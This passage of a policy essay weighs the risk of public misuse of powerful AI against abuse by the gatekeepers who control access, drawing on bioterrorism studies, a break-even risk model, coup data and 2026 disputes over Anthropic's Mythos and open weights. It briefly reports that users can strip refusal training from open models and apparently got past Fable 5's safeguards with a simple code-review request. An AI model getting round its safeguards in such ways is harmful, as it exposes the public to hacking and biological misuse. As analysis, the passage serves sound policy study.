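The trial's participants had an easier task than a terrorist would, since they did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or avoid the police. But a determined attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks, and the models tested are now more than a year old, which is a long time in AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

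The result surprised most specialists. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasting to predict it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The median forecast was that 27 percent would succeed with AI and 12 percent without it. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

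Parry and colleagues also asked for conditional forecasts. If a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the forecasters' median estimate of the danger would only about double, to 0.7 percent. One reason it would not rise more may be that the question covered accidental leaks from laboratories as well as deliberate attacks.

### From skill to expected deaths

Righetti tried to estimate from such test results how many people might die. He considered only attacks in which up to five people, acting without a larger organization, engineer a virus and start an epidemic. His model estimates how many people could carry out such an attack, how many of them would try in a given year, how often an attempt would lead to an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

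He estimates that about 89,000 people in the world could do it without help from advanced AI. He puts the share who would try each year at about 0.3 per million among laboratory biologists with doctorates and 0.03 per million among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. These estimates imply a 0.15 percent chance of such an epidemic each year.

He then supposes that future AI enables another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The number of capable people rises to about 981,000. The chance of an epidemic rises to 1.0 percent a year, or nearly 10 percent over a decade, and expected annual deaths rise by 12,000. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar estimates, with a median increase from 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year.

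The 10-point gain is an assumption about future AI, and the models in the laboratory trial fell far short of it. Righetti also assumes that nobody takes further precautions. But his estimate leaves out states and larger terrorist groups, so it does not cover all the biological risk from such an AI.

The weakest estimate in the model is the share of capable people who would try. For the biologists, Righetti puts it between 0.03 and 3 per million, a hundredfold range. How much someone distrusts the public, in the sense that matters here, depends largely on their estimate of this share. Two people could choose opposite ends of the range without contradicting the evidence. Righetti's range for the final risk is correspondingly wide, from 0.15 to 13 percent a year.

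### Whether defense can keep up

Amodei supports many of the same defenses against disease as Buterin, but he expects less of them. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to organize testing, vaccination and treatment. If each infected person infects three others and each round of infections takes five days, the twelfth round alone would infect more than 500,000 people after two months. A vaccine that took three months to develop and distribute would arrive too late to prevent those infections.

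Air filters already installed in buildings would not have this problem. Buterin's calculation that defenses could cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 18 is therefore more convincing for equipment installed in advance than for measures people have to organize during an outbreak. The disagreement is partly about whether governments and landlords will pay for such equipment before an attack has happened.

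Amodei is more hopeful about cyberattacks, because he thinks they are much less likely to kill people and that defenders could keep up if they invest enough. Someone who agreed with him might want strict controls on AI that can help make biological viruses but tolerate open models that are good at finding software flaws. However, a single very capable model may be able to do both, which makes it hard to restrict one ability and release the other.

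In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for relying on defense, with resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous AI from spreading, brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If one thief copies the weights, the whole policy may fail. Resilience means having many defenses in different places. For instance, a hospital with good offline backups can recover its records whichever model the attackers used. They warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience will be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

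This is a strong argument against making restricted access permanent, but a weaker one against using it to gain time. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, is especially critical of nonproliferation over periods longer than a couple of years, though she is open to using some of its methods in a broader strategy. A two-year delay could be very valuable if better defenses are two years away, but it achieves little if nobody is building them. Someone who comes to believe that defenses will be ready in time can switch from supporting restricted access to supporting wide access without trusting the public any more than before.

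### After the weights are public

Once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer ban a user, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. When AISI tested two leading open models, their safeguards barely hindered the tests.

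AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to someone with technical training but little knowledge of security to those that require ten years of experience. On these, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In the second kind, the model has to carry out a long attack on a simulated computer network by itself. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind and the simulated networks had no defenders. Through most of 2025, AISI had found a longer lag of six to ten months.

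AISI also estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, an open model four to seven months behind the best closed model could handle tasks roughly a third to a half as long. The open model may also be much cheaper to run. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

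Critics of restricted access can use the same evidence. Tom Uren, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), argues that open models have made it pointless to debate limits on Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* reaches a similar conclusion but expresses more fear of misuse. It faults Amodei for leaving open models out of *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that they are likely to undermine most or all of the defenses he proposes.

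This appeal to marginal risk is a strong argument against restricting a model that is no better than what people can already download, but a weaker one against restricting frontier models. GLM-5.2 matched models from February, but in April Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI regards the lag between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models. That benefit is real but temporary, and a government cannot extend it by restricting only its own country's developers if developers elsewhere keep releasing weights.

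Looking only at the marginal risk of each release can also hide a large total risk. Suppose each of ten successive releases increases the number of people able to carry out an attack by 20 percent. Each developer could truthfully say that its model added little, but together the ten releases would multiply that number by about six.

### Restraining the gatekeeper

Even if the first four premises are true, they show only that wide access is dangerous. Restricted access might be worse, and people who argue for it from misuse often don't compare the two. In the best evidence on misuse, the laboratory trial measured novices' skills, AISI measured a lag, and Righetti estimated deaths from terrorism. None of this work was designed to estimate what a gatekeeper might do, so anyone who argues for restricted access from these results alone is assuming that somebody can keep the gatekeeper in check.

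A small difference in this assumption can reverse the conclusion. Suppose restricted access would prevent all of the 12,000 additional deaths a year that Righetti expects in his scenario. It would still cause more deaths than it prevented, on average, if it added more than a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a tyranny that killed 12 million people. Two people could agree completely about biology, terrorism and alignment, yet one would favor restricted access because they put that chance at 1 in 10,000, and the other would oppose it because they put it at 1 in 100.

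Amodei discusses the assumption openly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposes regulating frontier AI somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if it found the risk from these dangers unacceptable, and the law would have to protect developers from political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

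He writes that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he wants checks on both. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop the government from buying personal data in bulk to analyze for surveillance. Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, would have a right to AI at least as capable as what the government uses in their case. For companies, he recommends independent oversight bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

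Amodei makes these proposals despite having limited faith in gatekeepers. In his earlier essay, he considers the use of AI to seize power likely to be a much greater worry than destruction by individuals and small groups. He fears the Chinese Communist Party most, but he is also concerned about democratic governments and AI companies. He still supports restricted access because he believes democracies can restrain themselves and their companies, and because he expects a worse outcome if an authoritarian state gets ahead. A reader who shared all his fears but doubted that the restraints would hold could reasonably reject his policy.

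Blocking a model's deployment keeps it from the public, but the developer would still have the weights. Its staff might go on using the model, and the government might get access too. Unless the law also limited such use, a block could give a few insiders the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned could make a coup possible. Officials would also have a lot of discretion, since almost any very capable model might speed up dangerous research. They could do almost nothing to reverse a release of open weights, so they would have to decide before publication, when outsiders have the least evidence to challenge them.

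Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome of its proposal. This gives people who distrust the company a reason to want someone else to write the rules, though it would not make the rules wrong. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* accepts that keeping out malicious users may be part of the solution, but considers the present restrictions excessive and probably bad for security in the long run.

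The comparison with aviation is helpful for testing and inspection but not for questions of power. Grounding an unsafe airliner gives a regulator no control over the passengers, but a government that keeps a model off the market may still be able to use it against the public. Rules about which models a government can block would therefore need to come with rules about which ones it can use.

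## Many weak actors against a few strong ones

Comparing the two fears means multiplying the number of actors by the chance that each one causes a catastrophe. Millions of people could misuse AI, each with a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, while a handful of gatekeepers each have a larger chance. Biosecurity researchers made a similar comparison before chatbots could explain laboratory work, asking whether amateurs or governments were more likely to cause a biological disaster.

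### How many steps an attack takes

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a chain of steps from the first intention to the release. An attacker must complete every step, and the chance of completing each one depends on the attacker's power, which roughly means resources. Power follows a power law, so the number of actors falls by a constant factor for every tenfold increase in power, and hobbyists vastly outnumber governments. The chance of success at each step follows an S-curve that is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for strong ones.

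Suppose, as an invented example, that a million weak actors each have a 10 percent chance of getting through any one step, ten strong actors each have a 90 percent chance, and all of them try. With eight steps, the expected number of successes is 0.01 among the weak actors and 4.3 among the strong. With three steps, it is 1,000 among the weak and about 7 among the strong. The weak overtake the strong when the number of steps drops from six to five.

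Sandberg and Nelson therefore conclude that a powerful actor would probably be behind any attack that occurred, but that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps in an attack falls. AI could have the same effect without removing any steps, by making some of them easy enough for nearly everyone to pass.

The model treats success at each step as independent, which probably understates the danger from weak actors. Several reviewers of Righetti's report on bioterrorism pointed out that a novice who succeeds at difficult laboratory work is likely to be unusually capable or persistent. Such a person would also be more likely than average to obtain materials and avoid the police.

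If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one matters most. Suppose that, for one of the three steps in the example, each weak actor had a one in ten million chance of success and each strong actor had a 50% chance. The expected number of successes among the weak actors would fall from 1,000 to 0.001, while the strong actors would still have about 4.

### Montague's objection

Michael Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), argues that biology has a step like this. To cause a global catastrophe, he writes, an engineered organism has to spread by itself and be new enough that defenders do not know how to respond. But if it is that new, its maker does not know how it will behave. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 25 genes, whereas its human hosts have about 27,000, as well as habits that affect whom they infect. Nobody could have predicted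 its spread from its genes alone. The designer of a new organism would have to test how it spreads, and test again after every change. Montague considers this tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps.

He concludes that lone attackers and careless scientists could not produce such an organism. States have the resources to, but they mostly have easier ways to make war. He worries more about mid-sized organizations that want to do harm, such as Aum Shinrikyo. He would put less effort into controlling who can get biological tools and more into detecting the large research program that an attacker would need. He does not expect AI to change this, because the attacker would be short of real-world data, which no amount of intelligence can replace.

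If Montague is right, far fewer people could cause a biological catastrophe than supporters of restricted access fear. But he judged the difficulty rather than measuring it. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any single step blocks every attempt, and compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places.

Montague's argument is also mainly about new organisms. He thinks a known disease such as smallpox would be less dangerous because doctors would recognize it and already know about vaccines and treatments. But Righetti's attackers copy a known virus, and he still assumed that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people if it took off. So Montague gives good reasons to doubt that a lone attacker could end civilization, but weaker reasons to doubt that one could kill millions. His argument does not apply to cyberattacks, since an attacker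 can easily test malicious software on a copy of the target.

Specialists still disagree about which actors to worry about. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes most of the risk to attackers outside governments, because many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Cassidy Nelson, who helped develop the risk-chain model, later wrote with Rebecca Hersman that lone terrorists with a virus get too much attention, and states and terrorist groups too little. Mauroni quotes them with approval in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. People who trust the same institutions could take either side in this dispute.

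### A break-even condition

A simple model can put misuse and abuse by gatekeepers on the same scale. Suppose N people have access to a strong AI, and each independently has a probability p of using it to cause a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When Np is small, this is very close to Np. For 10 million people with a probability of 1 in 10 billion each, Np is 0.001 and the exact chance is 0.0009995. The approximation fails when Np is large. If p were 1 in 10 million, Np would be 1, but the true chance would be about 63 percent.

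Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilization can last when many of its members are able to end it. The median survival time is about 0.7/Np years. For N, he uses the roughly 180,000 people who published at least five papers involving genetic techniques over eight years. If each had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of ending civilization, it would have an even chance of lasting 39 years. Sotos assumes that every attack succeeds completely, so this is not a forecast, but it shows how negligible individual risks can add up. He also points out that a single person who is certain to attack makes everyone else's restraint irrelevant. The average p may therefore depend almost entirely on a few people.

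Now suppose that restricted access leaves k gatekeepers in control, and that each has a probability q per year of seizing or abusing power on a catastrophic scale. If q is small, the chance that at least one does so is about kq. Restricted access still leaves a share s of the misuse risk, because thieves may steal a model and approved users may turn out to be dangerous. Wide access leaves a share r of the abuse risk, because a ruler may overpower people even if they have the same AI.

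The yearly risk is then about Np + rkq under wide access and sNp + kq under restricted access. If the two kinds of catastrophe are equally bad, restricted access is better when

(1 − s)Np > (1 − r)kq.

The left side is the misuse risk that restricted access removes, and the right side is the abuse risk that wide access removes. The table compares them for 10 million users, a p of 1 in 10 billion and five gatekeepers. All the numbers are illustrative.

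| Beliefs | Misuse risk removed by restricted access | Abuse risk removed by wide access | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts gatekeepers: q = 1 in 1,000, s = 0.2, r = 0.7 | 0.0008 | 0.0015 | Wide access |
| Trusts gatekeepers: q = 1 in 10,000, s = 0.2, r = 0.7 | 0.0008 | 0.00015 | Restricted access |
| Distrusts gatekeepers but doubts that wide access restrains them: q = 1 in 1,000, s = 0.2, r = 0.95 | 0.0008 | 0.00025 | Restricted access |
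| Trusts gatekeepers but doubts that restrictions work: q = 1 in 10,000, s = 0.9, r = 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.00015 | Wide access |

In the first two rows, trust in gatekeepers determines which policy is better. With s at 0.2 and r at 0.7, the policies are equally good when q is about 1 in 1,900, so people whose estimates fall on opposite sides of that figure should disagree about access even if they agree about everything else. Distrust of the public can also determine which policy is better. If the person in the first row doubled her estimate of p to 1 in 5 billion, she would switch to restricted access even if her trust in gatekeepers stayed the same.

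The other two rows show how trust can stop mattering. Someone very suspicious of governments may still support restricted access if she expects governments to have far more computing power than their opponents. If r were 1, wide access would do nothing to restrain gatekeepers, so even complete distrust would be no reason to prefer it. Someone who trusts gatekeepers may see no point in restrictions if foreign developers will soon release equally capable models.

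Even p and q depend only partly on trust, since p also depends on skill and q on opportunity. Two people who judge everyone's character the same way could therefore put very different numbers into the model.

### When misalignment cancels out

Misalignment adds a third risk to both policies. If it is equally likely under both, it adds the same amount to each total, whether 1 in a million or 1 in 10, and doesn't change which is lower. It might also prevent the other catastrophes by happening first, but that would reduce both of the other risks in the same proportion, so the ranking would stay the same. On that assumption, even a large disagreement about how likely misalignment is gives people no reason to favor different access policies.

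It no longer holds if one policy makes misalignment more likely. Writing m_W for the yearly misalignment risk under wide access and m_R for the risk under restricted access, restricted access is better when

(1 − s)Np + (m_W − m_R) > (1 − r)kq.

In the first row of the table, wide access is better by only 0.0007. If it raised the misalignment risk from 5 percent to 5.1 percent a year, perhaps because more developers would cut corners, restricted access would be better. In the second row, restricted access is better by 0.00065. If it raised the misalignment risk by the same tenth of a percentage point, perhaps because fewer outside researchers could look for flaws in the models, wide access would be better.

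Someone who puts the total risk of misalignment at 5 percent can easily believe that one of the two policies raises it by a tenth of a percentage point, and that difference may outweigh everything they believe about terrorists and governments. Someone who puts the total at 1 in 10,000 cannot believe this, because the increase alone would exceed their estimate. Pessimism about alignment can therefore change which policy a person prefers, but the direction depends on whether they think many developers or a few are more likely to get alignment right.

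### What history offers

Researchers have counted coups, mass killings and terrorist plots for decades. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, including 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Powell and Thyne introduced another list in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and still update it. They count only illegal and overt attempts by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive, and treat a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports that coups on that list removed 245 leaders from 1950 to 2024. If the world had an average of 150 countries in these periods, a country's yearly chance of a successful coup was roughly 4 percent based on the Cline Center's list and 2 percent based on Powell and Thyne's.

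Both figures are far above 1 in 1,000, but they are a poor guide to the risk in a rich country with a long history of elections. Daniel Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, used characteristics like these to estimate the yearly chance that democracy would break down in the United States. He got 0.0004, 0.006, 0.0007 or 0.0000002, depending on which of four datasets he used to define democracy, and he regards all of these as extremely low. On the first measure, Germany's risk in 1932 was 115 times as high as America's in 2018.

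Yet the model's conclusion depends on which of these estimates is used. If each of the five gatekeepers were as risky as the American government, with s at 0.2 and r at 0.7, the model would favor wide access under the estimates of 0.006 and 0.0007 and restricted access under the other two. A breakdown of democracy also need not be a catastrophe. The highest estimate is the chance that Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties, would stop classifying the United States as "free", and that could happen without anything like a permanent dictatorship.

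Counts of coups also leave out leaders who dismantle democracy after winning office. Treisman found that such leaders accounted for 49 percent of democratic breakdowns in data from Polity, a project that rates political systems, compared with 44 percent for coups. In the Freedom House data, which begin in 1972, these leaders' share was 76 percent. A government that controls access to AI would already be in office, so these cases may be a better guide to q than coups are.

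Treisman warns that historical patterns may change. Polity recorded the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020, though he considers that decision inconsistent with Polity's own criteria. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that many contemporary theories struggled to explain democratic decline in the United States, but that historically grounded approaches would have highlighted the risk.

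*Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024-25* explains that the Early Warning Project at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum looks for countries that resemble past cases in the year or two before a mass killing began. The project's December 2025 report gave India a 7.5 percent chance of a new mass killing by the end of 2026, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*. But the project counts any case in which an armed group, state or non-state, kills at least 1,000 noncombatants within a year because of their group identity. Estimating q from this forecast would require knowing how often a government is responsible and how often the killing becomes a thousand times worse.

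The evidence on terrorism is also hard to apply. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Of the 130 attempts involving biological agents, 26 succeeded. Hardly any of these cases were about starting an epidemic, so he had to judge which plotters might have tried to start one if they had been able to. Case studies suggested about 0.01 attempts per million science and engineering graduates per year. A comparison with plots to assassinate American presidents suggested about ten times as many.

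Righetti's range for the yearly risk of an epidemic with advanced AI, 0.15 to 13 percent, can replace Np in the model. For someone with the beliefs in the first row of the table, wide access would be slightly safer at the bottom of the range, and restricted access would be safer by a factor of about 70 at the top. This comparison assumes that an epidemic that kills millions and a gatekeeper's abuse of power are equally harmful.

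These records come from a world in which most would-be attackers lacked skill and most rulers needed many willing helpers, and AI could change both. They also cover states and armed groups, so they provide no direct evidence about AI companies. The absence of past disasters is weak evidence that the risk is low. Eighty years without a terrorist epidemic would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a yearly risk of up to 3.7 percent. Ruling out a yearly risk above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without an epidemic, under unchanged conditions. The same arithmetic applies to the absence of a permanent global tyranny.

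### What the model leaves out

The model assumes the two kinds of catastrophe are equally bad. A reader can drop this assumption by multiplying each side of the condition by the size of the corresponding loss. The person in the first row would switch to restricted access if she considered a misuse catastrophe more than about 1.9 times as bad as an abuse of power. The person in the second row would switch to wide access if he considered an abuse of power more than about 5.3 times as bad as misuse. Many people who expect a tyranny to last for centuries would put that ratio well above 5.3.

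It also assumes that everyone acts independently. Five AI companies in one country might all fall under the control of the same president. If they could only go wrong together, the yearly chance of abuse would be q rather than 5q, and the abuse risk that wide access removes in the first row would fall from 0.0015 to 0.0003. Restricted access would then appear better, but the comparison would be misleading because the loss from abuse would probably be greater with no rival gatekeeper left to resist. A successful attack might also inspire imitators, and several epidemics at once would be much harder to contain than the same number spread over decades. A major attack could also give a government a reason to claim emergency powers, so misuse could make abuse more likely.

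The formula counts each additional gatekeeper as another source of danger, but people who want several developers and governments to have comparable AI expect them to keep one another in check. If these people are right, q falls as k rises, and five gatekeepers may be safer than one.

Finally, q can change over time, because it depends on oversight, which may weaken as the gatekeeper becomes more powerful. If q started at 1 in 10,000 and doubled every year, it would pass the break-even point of 1 in 1,900 within three years. Someone who expected this could support temporary restrictions on access and still oppose permanent ones.

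## Two disputes of 2026 over who decides on access

The break-even model assumes every gatekeeper is equally likely to abuse its power, but real gatekeepers differ and often distrust one another. In 2026 the American government and Anthropic both wanted to keep some very capable models from most of the public, yet neither would give the other final authority over how people use AI. In a dispute over open weights that summer, Amodei, who fears seizures of power more than terrorism, disagreed with companies that defended open weights as a remedy for concentrated power. Neither dispute was simply between people who trust gatekeepers and people who don't.

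### Mythos and the Pentagon

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos to a limited group of companies and institutions so that they could fix flaws in their own software, in a program called Project Glasswing. The company considered the model too good at finding such flaws to distribute more widely, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). About 200 firms had access by early June, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic chose them, so at this point a private company was deciding who got access.

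By then Anthropic was already in conflict with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a meeting on February 24 at which Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

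Anthropic refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. He wrote that surveillance is a concern because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a complete picture of anyone's life. He argued that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that proper oversight does not exist yet, but he allowed that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense. More reliable models would therefore weaken his case against the weapons but not his case against surveillance, which they might strengthen.

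Reliability does not seem to have divided the two sides. According to Lin, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over his department. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth carried out his threat to label the company a risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the justification, cited Anthropic's ability to alter the model. He also cited an executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which made Michael doubt the software would keep working when the military needed it.

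Much of this justification failed in Lin's court. Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, and it has no access to the model after deployment. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that the department could not trust the company. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer had already suggested in May that trust was the main issue. The concession is good evidence for the thesis because the parties came to agree about how risky the technology was but still disagreed about who should control it. However, a concession in a lawsuit is not a full statement of anyone's alignment views.

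On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. But on September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions", but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic had said it has no remote off switch for Claude. The judges answered that the department will keep needing new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one's behavior by training it. Their reasoning fits Baier's account of discretion, except that it requires no ill will.

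Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November.

Some people would accept a government gatekeeper because courts can restrain it, and this dispute gives them mixed evidence. A judge overruled the president and the defense secretary, but her final ruling took six months, though an earlier order had let Anthropic keep its contracts with agencies outside the Pentagon. In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, partly because it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during a war. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, where governments also have the strongest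 reasons to want AI that nobody else can use.

### From voluntary tests to approved partners

Trump's officials had generally opposed AI regulation, but the hacking abilities of Mythos worried them. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the period was 90 days until companies lobbied against it. The order also forbids agencies to treat the arrangement as a mandatory licensing system, according to Gao (2026), a reporter for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On June 5, the administration told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products.

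Anthropic then released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards that pass questions about hacking and biology to a different model. It reserved Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards, for a smaller group. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to make sure it complied.

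The government cited national security and apparently feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company argued, in effect, that the marginal risk was close to zero, because the flaws were minor and already known and other public models could find them too. It added that no developer can make safeguards perfect. It objected to officials blocking a model without the kind of legal process it had called for, but not to the government having the power to block models.

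Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted American companies and agencies. OpenAI announced the same day that, at the government's request, it would at first release its new GPT-5.6 models only to government-approved partners. On June 30 the department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day. The restrictions had lasted only 18 days, although Howard had doubted that governments would give up such measures easily.

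In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would also need the government's explicit approval for the lists of partners who get early access to their cyber models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the approvals would come through a new program called Gold Eagle. CNBC's sources were two unnamed people. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. Both accounts could be roughly true, since a company that has just had to switch off its best models has a strong reason to volunteer.

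David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI and crypto czar, feared that such restrictions would help China overtake the United States. In a post quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, he wrote that Trump had promised to win the AI race by favoring innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". Chatham House objected more to the restrictions' unpredictability. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, then lost it within days. Shutting out allied countries' safety institutes also leaves fewer people to study the risks, and restrictions just before release do not slow development inside the companies.

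Dean Ball, now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had joined a brief on Anthropic's side in the Pentagon case. In July he signed a statement asking the US government to prepare ways of slowing AI down, so he does not oppose every government role.

### Trusting a company but not its government

Four security experts might agree that only vetted users should have Mythos if the vetting is honest, yet disagree about who should do it. One who trusts Anthropic but not the administration would want Anthropic to choose the users and would oppose Gold Eagle. One who trusts the administration but not Anthropic would want officials to choose. One who trusts both would accept either list. One who trusts neither might prefer open weights, or want nobody to build such a model.

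Trust in governments and trust in developers are therefore separate variables. On a survey that asked only about trust in "the people in charge of AI", someone who trusts Anthropic but not the administration might get the same middling score as someone with the reverse view, although they would be on opposite sides of the dispute over partner lists.

Trust in a developer and trust in the government can still depend on each other. Anthropic disabled its best models almost immediately when the Commerce Department wrote to it. Someone who supports restricted access because she trusts a developer therefore has to consider whether the government could take over the developer's decisions. If it could, she should not consider abuse by the developer much less likely than abuse by the government. The Pentagon had the opposite worry, that a developer that trains the military's models could limit what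 an elected government can do.

### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. American officials had already considered limits on Chinese models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one idea was to let American companies host such models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another was to put Chinese developers on a trade blacklist. After Kimi K3 appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), which he called theft.

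Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organizations responded on July 24 with a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that developers lose control of the weights they release. But they argue that defenders need models of comparable strength to the advanced AI that attackers already use. They add that many independent researchers can find flaws in an open model. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology "in the hands of a few providers".

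This distrust is milder than Howard's or Buterin's. The signatories worry about providers that outsiders cannot inspect, that hackers might breach, or that might lock in their customers. They do not mention coups, and one of them, Palantir, works with the American military. They ask the government to help startups get computing power but to avoid premature restrictions on open models.

The three companies with the leading closed models, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not among the first 25 signatories. Anthropic never joined, but Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed by August 3, and a later version of the letter also lists Amazon and SpaceX.

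A company's signature on the letter is weak evidence of whom it trusts. OpenAI signed even though it had recently limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners. This was consistent, because the letter does not require anyone to publish their own best model. Commercial interest may also explain some signatures, and Anthropic's refusal to sign.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered on July 27 in a post that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, then use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He also fears, to a lesser degree, that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment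 problems.

He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would address neither fear. The most dangerous Chinese model might be one that the army and the security ministry keep to themselves, and the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three measures instead:

- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, which cannot yet make enough of its own
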